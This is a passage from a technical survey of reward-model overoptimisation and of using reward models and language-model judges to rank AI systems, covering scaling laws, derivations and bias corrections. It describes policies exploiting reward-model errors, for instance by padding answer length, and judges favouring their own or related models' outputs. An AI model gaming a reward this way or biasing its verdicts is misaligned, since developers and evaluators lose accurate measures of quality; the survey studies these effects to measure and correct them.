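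The size of the policy mattered less than the team expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. This is some evidence that a more capable policy does not exploit a reward model's errors sooner, but it comes from only two policies, both small by present standards. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves may not hold for systems capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

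Later experiments with larger reward models support the trend, with exceptions. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best style-corrected results on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts. Training against the smallest tended to raise the proxy reward by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest. The largest also raised accuracy on the AIME 2025 maths competition by about 3%, but the choice of reward model changed results on coding tests by less than 1%.

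*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compared reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data. The larger one led to better results in maths, science and coding when the policy sampled more than two answers per prompt. On AlignBench, a Chinese test that includes many open-ended questions, the smaller one led to better results. The paper suggests this happened because the larger model had overfitted noise in the preference labels, but it did not test this.

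Size also affects some kinds of preference more than others. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured their loss on held-out comparisons. On tests that involve spotting factual errors or irrelevant answers, the loss fell steadily with more training data. On some harder tests of coding and science, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse with more data, and only larger models improved. These results measure the reward models alone, not how much better a policy trained against them would be.

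### What α and β may measure

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An existing classification lists four ways this can happen, and Gao and colleagues linked two of them to the coefficients α and β.

One effect is selection on noise, which makes gold reward rise by less than proxy reward but never makes it fall if the errors are normal and independent of quality. The team therefore linked this effect to α. The amount by which α falls short of the proxy reward's slope is the part of the apparent gain that was only noise.

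Reward models can also fail outside their training distribution. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may learn to reward length without limit. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. The team expected such failures to cause most of the eventual decline in gold reward, and so linked them to β. This would mean that β falls with size because larger reward models generalise better to unfamiliar outputs.

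This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. When a reader objected online that the two effects should not separate so neatly, Gao and colleagues agreed that only some of the noise effect separates cleanly. The constant α in reinforcement learning also fits this account poorly, since a larger reward model should be less noisy and give a steeper initial rise. Heavy-tailed noise can also make gold reward fall without any change in the kind of output, as simulations by Gui and colleagues showed. This matters most for best-of-n selection, where every high-scoring answer, however rare, comes from the same policy that wrote the reward model's training pairs.

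### How much more data helps

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size performed close to chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not need much less data to reach the threshold, though Gao and colleagues mention that this contradicts some of their other internal results.

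The team checked whether the proxies trained on small datasets did poorly only because they had too few training steps. A reward model that always predicts 50% has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes over them gave 0.684, with no change in gold reward after optimisation. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons took as many steps as the four passes, but it lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave clearly better results.

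The loss on held-out comparisons may indicate how much optimisation a proxy can withstand. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss would do equally well, whether the loss came from model size or from data, and found weak evidence for this. But small differences in loss are not a reliable guide. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies that differed only in random seed, and the one with the highest loss was not overoptimised, while some with lower losses were.

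α and β did not change as cleanly with the amount of data as they did with size, and the team proposed no formula for it.

### Comparing the two methods at the same divergence

Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection does for the same gain. The KL divergence from the starting policy grows with the logarithm of n in best-of-n selection. Gao and colleagues found that it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, because each step starts from a policy that earlier steps have changed.

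In the runs by Coste and colleagues, PPO reached a much higher divergence than best-of-n selection. Selecting the best of 12,500 samples gave a divergence of 8.4 and took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs for 1,000 prompts, including scoring. Their charts of PPO runs extend to 150, though this figure is rough because their estimate of divergence is accurate only when the trained policy is close to the initial one. Best-of-n selection would need more than a billion samples per prompt to reach even 20.

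Much of the extra divergence in reinforcement learning may be unrelated to quality. Suppose a policy begins 10% of its replies with "Sure" and training raises this to 100%, with no other change. The divergence is log 10, or 2.3, about the same as for best-of-26 selection, but the replies are no better. Best-of-n selection makes few such changes because it only picks among outputs the original policy generated.

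Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out how much reward any method could gain at a given divergence. Their starting point is the optimal policy π\*, for which log(π\*/π_ref) = r/λ − log Z. Averaging this equation over the outputs of π\*, and then over those of the reference policy, gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{\lambda} - \log Z, \qquad -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}{\lambda} - \log Z.$$

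Subtracting one from the other removes log Z:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \lambda\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big].$$

This holds for any distribution of rewards. If the rewards are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the formula reduces to the straight line in √KL. Researchers can estimate the limit from scored samples of the reference policy, without training anything.

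Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared this limit with real results on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n selection came close to it, while PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below. The limit applies to whichever reward the method optimises, so the comparison shows how efficiently each method raises that reward. It does not show that best-of-n selection gives people better answers.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection look much more alike when Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against proxy reward instead of divergence. At first, reinforcement learning needs a somewhat larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaks at a higher gold reward. Proxy reward is therefore better than divergence for comparing how far two methods have optimized against the same reward model.

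### A law for preference data

Aouad and colleagues asked how the achievable gain depends on both M, the number of comparisons, and K, the limit on KL divergence. Their answer is that it grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The smaller of K and the number of comparisons limits the gains. A larger K does not help when there are few comparisons, because the reward model lacks the information to use it. If K is small, the policy can't move far enough to benefit from more comparisons.

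They derive this from a simplified model. There is a large collection of possible answers, and each has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The reference policy picks a relevant answer without any knowledge of the rewards. The optimised policy first sees the results of M comparisons. If Δ is its average gain in gold reward, then

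$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, once using only K and once using only M.

**The limit from divergence.** For any function f of the outputs,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

This follows from the exact solution for policy optimisation with f as the reward and a penalty of 1. The objective then equals log Z minus a KL divergence, and a divergence is never negative. Now let f be t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. The reference policy chooses without regard to reward, so R is an ordinary normal variable under it, and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

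$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

**The limit from data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The policy has learned nothing about any other answer, so choosing one of those gives an average reward of μ and no gain. At best, the policy picks the best relevant answer among those compared. Let Z now stand for how far that answer's reward exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Since e^(tZ) is no larger than 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R_i − μ)) over the relevant compared answers, and there are at most 2pM of these on average,

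$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The exponential function curves upwards, so e^(tE[Z]) is no larger than E[e^(tZ)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

$$\Delta \le \mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This is the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its smallest value is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits hold, so the smaller one applies.

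Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this bound. Their policy compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which takes at most M comparisons and reveals the complete ranking. The best relevant answer among them gives a gain of about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))) if K is large enough. Because log √M is half of log M, the gain for large budgets is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. Random errors in the labels do not change the form of the law, because each answer is in many comparisons and the errors average out.

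In this model, the divergence K should grow with log(pM). Ten times as much data supports an increase in K of only 2.3, which in best-of-n selection means a tenfold increase in n. The upper bound levels off when K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), but it does not fall. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from flaws in a trained reward model that this bound does not describe.

### Testing the law

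To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n selection at many values of n, and recorded each reward model's highest average gold reward across those values.

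They also tested an idealised form of policy optimisation without training a policy. They weighted each of the 8,192 answers in proportion to e^(r/λ), as in the exact solution, and calculated the weighted average gold reward.

The table compares several formulas of the form a + b·f(M) by R², the share of the variation each formula explains, for some of the settings. The last column gives the result of a test of whether √log M predicts better than log M, corrected for multiple comparisons.

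| Reward model, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 1.000 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.392 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, reweighting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 1.000 |
| 4B, exact labels, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.002 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. For the smallest reward model, the test could not separate the two in any setting, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. With exact labels, the test favoured √log M for the two larger reward models. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because √log M plotted against log M is almost a straight line over this range, deviating by at most about 4% of its total rise.

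Under either formula, the returns from more data diminish slowly. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M from 3.21 to 3.55, or about 11%. The measured gain need not rise by the same percentage, because the fitted formula also includes the constant a. Each tenfold increase adds a little less than the one before: 0.38b from 3,000 to 30,000, 0.34b from 30,000 to 300,000, and a predicted 0.31b from 300,000 to 3 million.

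The fit is close from 600 comparisons upwards, so a sharp threshold near 2,000 like the one Gao and colleagues found is unlikely here. Their threshold may be specific to their older models or training setup.

### Limits of the evidence

The experiment by Aouad and colleagues supports the shape of the law better than the explanation behind it. None of the answers to the 128 test prompts had appeared in a training comparison, so if the model's "answers" were literal pieces of text, the proof would predict no gain. The "answers" have to stand for kinds of answer that recur across prompts. The experiment did not measure p, which on this reading is a rough measure of how well preferences carry over from one prompt to another.

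The size of the predicted gain depends on p, which is unknown. Best-of-8,192 selection has a divergence of about 8. If p were 1, the data limit would exceed this divergence after about 1,500 comparisons, and the upper bound would stop rising. The measured peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons, so either p is small or real reward models learn far less from each comparison than the bound allows.

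The study also increased the number of comparisons only by adding prompts, so we can't tell from it whether 300,000 comparisons on a few prompts would help as much as the same number on 1,000 prompts. On all four prompts that the team examined, the gold rewards were not normally distributed and had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. The fit still held, so it may not require normally distributed rewards.

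The test of policy optimisation has a more serious limit because it only reweights 8,192 sampled answers. Reweighting can't produce an answer outside that sample, whereas reinforcement learning can make a once-rare output common. The test therefore leaves out the outputs on which a reward model is most likely to fail, so we don't yet know whether the law holds for a trained policy.

Both studies also use a gold reward model in place of people. Gao and colleagues note in the conference version of their paper that this gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. A 3-billion-parameter proxy may reproduce a 6-billion-parameter gold model well while sharing many of its mistakes about what people want. The studies may therefore overstate the benefit of a larger reward model, especially for the largest proxies.

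## Using a reward model to evaluate and rank systems

The scaling experiments used the gold reward model only to grade outputs that other reward models had selected. Developers use reward models and prompted judges in much the same way to compare finished systems. The main concern is whether the judge's errors cancel out over many prompts or consistently favour the same system.

### From scores to a ranking

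In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues describe four components of a ranking pipeline: the prompts, the judge, the type of judgement, and the aggregation method, which turns the judge's scores or verdicts into one number per system.

The simplest way to combine scores is to average them for each system. Each prompt's scores have an arbitrary zero point, which cancels out because every system answers the same prompts, but differences in spread between prompts remain. If system A scores one point above system B on nine prompts and 20 points below it on the tenth, B has the higher average. A's win rate is still 90%, because a win rate counts each prompt equally regardless of the margin.

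To rank many systems, researchers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model to the wins and losses, estimating one strength for each system instead of a score for each output.

Comparing every pair of 63 systems takes 1,953 comparisons per prompt, so developers often compare each system only with a fixed anchor, which takes 62. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) studies the choice of anchor. A very weak or very strong anchor makes the other systems hard to tell apart. For example, two systems with strengths 3 and 4 above the anchor's would beat it 95% and 98% of the time, but they would beat an anchor halfway between them 38% and 62% of the time.

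Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, has a reward model that can replace human voters. Its AutoEval method takes prompts and responses from the live site and has the target system answer the same prompts. It converts the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses into a probability that the target wins, then combines these fractional votes with human votes on other systems to calculate the target's rating. Counting only the winner on each prompt would exaggerate small leads. If the reward model gives system A a 70% chance of winning on every prompt, counting winners gives A a win rate of 100%, while averaging the probabilities gives 70%.

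### How random errors affect a win rate

Let w be the share of comparisons in which people prefer A's answer to B's, and suppose the judge agrees with people with probability q whichever system wins. The judge favours A when people prefer A and it agrees, or when people prefer B and it disagrees. Its observed win rate for A is therefore

$$w_{\text{obs}} = qw + (1-q)(1-w) = (1-q) + (2q-1)w.$$

With q = 0.8, a true win rate of 60% becomes 56%. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

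$$w_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac12 = (2q-1)\left(w-\tfrac12\right),$$

so random errors multiply A's lead by 2q − 1, which is 0.6 here. The better system stays ahead as long as q is above one half.

A smaller lead takes more comparisons to detect. The random error in a win rate shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a judge that is correct with probability q needs roughly 1/(2q − 1)² times as many comparisons as a perfect judge. This factor is 2.8 for q = 0.8, 11 for q = 0.65 and 25 for q = 0.6. For example, if the true win rate is 60%, a perfect judge needs about 93 comparisons for a 95% interval to exclude a tie. A judge with q = 0.8 reduces the observed win rate to 56% and needs about 263. Automatic verdicts are often inexpensive enough for developers to collect the extra comparisons.

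Position bias is the tendency of a prompted judge to favour the answer it reads first or second. If each system appears equally often in both positions, the bias favours neither system and mostly adds noise, so it is nearly harmless for ranking systems. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that the bias was more noticeable between systems of similar quality and could almost disappear when their quality differed greatly.

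### How bias affects a win rate

Now suppose the judge is right with probability q_A when A's answer is better and q_B when B's is better. Then

$$w_{\text{obs}} = q_A w + (1-q_B)(1-w).$$

A judge might be right 90% of the time when A's answer is better and 70% of the time when B's is. If people prefer A's answer in 45% of comparisons, the judge picks A's in 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.55, or 57%, of them. It wrongly ranks A first, although its overall accuracy on these pairs is 79%, almost the same as that of the unbiased judge above. It would rank B first only if people preferred B's answer in more than two-thirds of comparisons.

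More data narrows the confidence interval around the observed win rate but doesn't correct the error in it. After 10,000 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from 56% to 58%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge with these two accuracy rates at 21 true scores between 0 and 100%, with 1,000 verdicts in each run. The usual 95% interval almost never contained the true score, except at a few of those values.

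The bias also depends on the true win rate. This judge overrates A when w is below 75%, is correct on average at 75%, and underrates A above that. A developer who checks the judge on one pair of systems may therefore find no bias and still get a misleading result for another pair.

### Accuracy on pairs and accuracy on systems

How well a judge ranks systems depends on how its errors are distributed among them, which pairwise accuracy does not measure. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, predicted individual votes poorly but ranked language models almost as people did. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) studied the question on a larger scale with 48 judges: eight reward models, and ten language models with four scoring methods each. Each judge scored the answers of 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts, and they compared the resulting rankings with human votes from Chatbot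 Arena.

The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a Kendall's τ of 0.83, meaning it ordered about 91% of system pairs as people did. An 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 0.82, as did GPT-4o. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best scoring and aggregation method for each model. Judges that did better on RewardBench were not always better at ranking systems. The scoring method mattered nearly as much as the choice of language model, and asking for a verbal or numerical rating generally worked better than asking for a comparison with an anchor.

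Many judges exaggerated the difference between systems, although the random-error formula predicts that they would understate it. When people preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often gave it a win rate above 90%. Random errors with q = 0.8 would have lowered the 80% to 68%. One possible explanation is that individual people disagree, while a judge can make the majority's choice every time. If 70% of people prefer A's answer on every prompt, A's human win rate is 70%, but a judge that always follows the majority gives it 100%. Another is that judges rely on simple cues that strong systems share. Gera and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. They also found that judges that exaggerated more tended to rank systems better (a correlation of 0.55).

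Judges whose bias varied more from one system to another tended to rank the systems less accurately (a correlation of −0.56). Many judges also shared the same biases. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but the judges' median rank for it was 38th, and many judges put Athene-70B first. Averaging several judges would not remove a bias that most of them share.

#### Which pairs matter most

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain why two judges with equal pairwise accuracy can produce different rankings. If two items differ in strength by Δ, the Bradley–Terry model gives a verdict for the stronger item a log probability of log σ(Δ) and a verdict for the weaker item log σ(−Δ), a difference of Δ. A verdict for the weaker item is therefore only slight evidence against the correct ranking when Δ = 0.1, but strong evidence against it when Δ = 3.

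In a simulation, several judges each agreed with human choices exactly 60% of the time but made their errors on different pairs. The judges' rankings became much less accurate as more of the errors fell on pairs that were far apart in quality.

Six small language models ranked 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality. Gemma-3-4B picked the same text regardless of which came first in only 22% of the readability pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. But their rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' rankings, at 0.68 and 0.69. Across the twelve combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on the pairs furthest apart in quality, but at only 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs.

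The result rests on only twelve points and comes from ranking texts, not chatbots. Still, it suggests that a benchmark full of close pairs is a poor way to choose a judge for systems that differ widely. Close pairs matter more when the systems are nearly equal, as they often are at the top of a leaderboard.

#### Changing the judge

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether different judges produce similar rankings. They had five language models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems, each comparison in both orders. The median τ with the human ranking was 0.67, although they had preregistered a prediction that it would exceed 0.8.

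In the table, κ measures agreement with individual votes, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The last two columns cover the 23 pairs of systems that had a statistically clear winner in the human votes.

| Judge | κ | Kendall's τ | Pairs with a clear winner | Correct winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
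| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |

The two best judges agreed only weakly with individual votes but still found nearly every winner. With 25 verdicts, they found the right winner at least 95% of the time on 22 of the 23 pairs, whereas eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes. Choosing a suitable judge mattered more than collecting more verdicts, since the other three judges never reached that reliability on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, even with the largest samples tested.

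Agreement between two judges was weak evidence that they were right. Requiring a second judge to confirm the winner removed most of Luna's mistakes, but only eight of the 23 pairs still had a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite picked the same winner in all 23, including the one pair they both got wrong. Han and Kim also describe a September 2026 study in which Arena had twelve models judge 1,460 recent comparisons. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time, partly because people disagree with each other.

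Nine systems is a small sample, and Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. The larger Claude models matched the voters' preferences less closely than the smaller one did, but they may have put more weight on correctness and less on presentation. The study does not establish whose preferences were better.

Judges seem to agree more when the task is specific. In *ARE-bench* (2026), two language models checked the work of research agents against a list of requirements and gave the same verdict on 93% of 9,874 items. Most of the disagreement came from one judge being more lenient, which need not change the order of the systems. Rankings from three judges had pairwise correlations of 0.93 to 0.96, but the study had no human labels to check the judges against. On creative marketing work, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that judges' rankings typically correlated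 with those of human panels at 0.35 or less, and that changing the judge often reordered the systems.

### Bias towards length, style and a judge's own outputs

A reward model's preference for long answers does little harm if all the systems write at about the same length, but otherwise it favours the wordier systems on every prompt. This is probably why the length-only baseline in Preference Proxy Evaluations ranked systems poorly.

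The RM-Bench results give an idea of how much a style bias can matter. Suppose system A always used the fancier style, and the judge was as accurate as Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, which was right 88.9% of the time when the fancier answer was better and 42.1% when it was worse. If people preferred A 45% of the time, the formula for a biased judge gives an observed win rate of 72%. With the leading reward model on RM-Bench, which was right 93.5% of the time even when the worse answer was fancier, the observed rate would be at most 49%, so the right system would still rank first. Real systems usually differ less in style than the answers in this test, so the 72% figure probably overstates the effect of the bias.

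The phrasing of an answer can also bias a judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on safety comparisons and found that apologetic or wordy phrasing could significantly distort their verdicts on which source of answers was safer. A developer could therefore raise a system's safety score by training it to apologise more.

A judge may also favour its own outputs. When LLaMA-3-70B was the only judge in *Decentralized Arena* (2025), it ranked itself first and a related fine-tuned model second. Some apparent self-preference is legitimate, since a strong model's answer may be the better one. Han and Kim accounted for this by comparing each judge's verdicts with human votes on the same answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's systems 10 percentage points higher than the voters did, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored Google's 16 points higher. But Claude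 Haiku 4.5 scored Anthropic's systems 10 points lower, and GPT-6 Luna preferred Anthropic's systems to those of its own developer, OpenAI.

These figures are harder to interpret because of the judges' tendency to exaggerate differences. Voters put the three Anthropic systems at the bottom of the ranking and a Google system at the top, so a judge that only exaggerated the voters' preferences would seem biased against Anthropic and towards Google, as Haiku and Flash-Lite did. Opus rated Anthropic's systems more favourably than the voters did, which is better evidence of self-preference. It ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters ranked it seventh.

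Hiding the author of an answer only partly reduces a judge's preference for its own answers. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced this self-preference, but it returned when they removed the stylistic differences more completely. Judges may therefore recognise or favour something in the content of their own answers as well as the wording.

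### Correcting a judge with human labels

If a developer has human labels for some of the comparisons, they can estimate the judge's bias and remove it. Lee and colleagues do this by solving the bias formula for the true win rate:

$$\hat w = \frac{w_{\text{obs}} + q_B - 1}{q_A + q_B - 1}.$$

For the judge that turned 45% into 57%, this gives (0.57 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.45. In practice, q_A and q_B are estimates from the labelled sample, and dividing by 0.6 magnifies their errors.

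Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, estimates the judge's average error directly. The judge gives verdicts f on a large set of N comparisons, and people give labels y on m comparisons that the judge also assesses. Each verdict or label is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. The estimate is

$$\hat w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j - f_j).$$

The first term is the judge's win rate, and the second corrects its average error. When N is very large, the variance is Var(y − f)/m, compared with Var(y)/m for human labels alone. The method therefore needs fewer human labels if the judge's errors vary less than the labels do. A tuned version multiplies f by a constant λ in both terms, so a poor judge gets less weight. With the best λ, the variance is (1 − ρ²)Var(y)/m, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. This reduces the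 number of human labels needed for the same variance by a fraction ρ².

The table compares these methods on the same example. The true win rate is 45%, the judge gives unlimited verdicts, and people label 200 randomly chosen comparisons.

| Method | Average estimate | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 57% | close to ±0 |
| Human labels alone | 45% | ±6.9 |
| Solving the bias formula | 45% | ±9.1 |
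| Prediction-powered inference | 45% | ±6.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 45% | ±5.5 |

The tuned method matches the precision of 200 human labels with about 127, or 36% fewer. If the two systems are equally good and the judge is equally accurate for both, ρ equals 2q − 1, where q is the judge's accuracy. A judge with 65% accuracy then reduces the number of labels needed by only 9%, compared with 36% at 80% accuracy and 64% at 90%. A better reward model therefore reduces the need for human labels, but a moderately good one does not reduce it by much.

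Han and Kim cite a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt that, if a judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates, correcting its bias can save at most half of the labels. This is a problem when evaluating the newest models, because a stronger judge may not exist.

Solving the bias formula is less precise in the example, but it can reuse labels from a comparison with a different true win rate. Suppose the human labels came from a pair of systems for which w was 75%. The judge's average error is zero for that pair, so prediction-powered inference would leave the 57% unchanged. The bias formula would still give 45%, provided that the judge's two accuracy rates were the same for both pairs. This fails if the judge favours one system's style, so it is safest to use human labels for outputs from the systems being compared. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad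 Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and has a version that lets the judge's reliability vary between kinds of output.

Correcting win rates does not always improve a ranking. Lee and colleagues ranked six older language models from Chatbot Arena data, with human labels on 10% of the comparisons. The correction raised the share of trials with exactly the right order from 0% to 37% when Gemini 3 Flash was the judge and from 7% to 40% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With GPT-4.1, it lowered the share from 86% to 46%, because the noise it added outweighed the bias it removed. When 40% of the comparisons had human labels, the correction raised GPT-4.1's share from 61% to 75%.

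### Scoring a system with the model that shaped it

Evaluation is circular when the reward model used to judge a system was also used to train it or select its outputs. Best-of-n selection is the clearest case. If a reward model picks the best of sixteen samples and then compares it with a new sample, it scores its own pick higher 16/17 of the time, or 94%, even if its scores are random numbers assigned once to each output. Under the joint normal model, the true win rate could be 87%, if the scores have a correlation of 0.8 with quality, or 50%, if they have none. The 94% figure therefore doesn't show whether the answers improved.

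Training causes the same problem, because it makes the policy produce more of the outputs that the reward model overrates. Prediction-powered inference can measure the resulting bias, but only with human labels on the new policy's outputs, because labels on the old policy's outputs do not cover the errors that training has made common.

When machine translation researchers rerank candidate translations with a learned metric, or use the metric in minimum Bayes risk decoding, scores on that metric tend to rise more than human ratings do. Evaluating with a different learned metric may not solve the problem, since developers often train these metrics on ratings from the same yearly translation competitions. Researchers therefore treat automatic scores for such systems with caution and rely on human ratings for the final comparison.

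A second reward model helps more when it shares fewer errors with the first. Suppose a developer selects outputs with one reward model and scores them with another, and each model's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with quality. If the models' errors are independent, their scores have a correlation of 0.64 with each other, and the developer can recover the true gain in quality by dividing the gain in the second model's scores by 0.8. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the same calculation overstates the gain by 25%.

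A judge can be indirectly related to a system through the system's training data. Developers often train a smaller student model on the outputs of a stronger one. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favour students related to them, for instance when the judge belongs to the same model family as the model that generated the student's training data. They conclude that this bias is harder to detect than previously known biases. Leaderboard readers may not know which model produced a system's training data.

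A leaderboard can also inflate scores when developers use it to choose which version of a system to release. In an experiment by Frick and colleagues with about 2,000 votes per model, the 95% intervals for the ratings were roughly ±10 points, which implies a standard error of about 5. If a developer enters ten equally good versions and reports the highest rating, that rating will be about 8 points too high on average. For comparison, the nine policies the team had trained spanned only 44 points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised private testing of this kind on Chatbot Arena, and Arena disputed some of its claims. New votes remove this inflation because their errors are independent of the earlier ones, whereas new verdicts from the same biased judge would repeat the old errors.

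### Experiments with a learned gold reward

A learned gold reward is an imperfect measure of what people prefer, so an experiment that uses it to measure success can be wrong. The joint normal model gives a rough idea of how wrong. Let r_PG be the correlation between proxy and gold reward, and r_GH the correlation between gold reward and what people prefer. Best-of-n selection by the proxy then raises gold reward by r_PG mₙ, where mₙ is again the expected maximum of n standard normal variables.

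If the proxy learned about people's preferences only through the gold model's labels, its correlation with them is r_PG × r_GH, and

$$\text{gain for people} = r_{GH} \times \text{gain in gold reward}.$$

If r_GH is 0.6, a measured gain of 1.41 standard deviations corresponds to a gain of 0.85 for people. Since this factor is the same for every proxy, the experiment exaggerates the gains but ranks the proxies correctly. This is the best case for studies that train all their proxies on labels from one gold model, such as those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton and of Aouad and colleagues.

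The ranking can fail when the proxies learned from different sources. Compare a proxy trained on the gold model's labels with one trained on human labels, at n = 16:

| Proxy trained on | Correlation with gold reward | Correlation with people | Gain in gold reward | Gain for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold model's labels | 0.80 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.85 |
| Human labels | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.24 | 0.97 |

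The first proxy would do better in the experiment even though people would benefit more from the second. This objection could apply to the comparison of four public reward models by Razin and colleagues, since a reward model could do well partly because it shares the gold model's training data or biases. It applies less to their finding that variance affects the speed of training, because that finding follows from a proof that holds for any gold reward.

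The joint normal model also leaves out the most serious failure, which is that strong optimisation can produce outputs that even the gold model overrates. The measured peak then comes later than the true one, which is one reason such experiments give only a lower bound on overoptimisation. Because the gold model's error may grow with optimisation, experimenters can check for this by collecting human labels at several points along the curve, including the most heavily optimised outputs.

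Frick and colleagues used human votes instead of a learned gold reward. They trained nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each on the preferences of a different reward model, and put these and three unmodified models on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes.

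## Whether benchmark scores predict results in selection and training

Frick and colleagues used those votes to check which measures of a reward model predict the quality of the policy it trains. Accuracy on individual human votes predicted policy quality well, and better than scores on the original RewardBench did. The test was fairly undemanding, though, because each reward model chose pairs from a fixed pool of outputs and the policies learned from those pairs through DPO. No reward model had to score outputs from a policy trained on its choices. The nine policies also received similar ratings.

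Developers would like benchmark scores to predict training results well because testing reward models in training takes much more time and compute. Malik and colleagues ran RewardBench 2 on a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model in about eight minutes, while each of their PPO training runs took two days on 16 GPUs.

### Early comparisons

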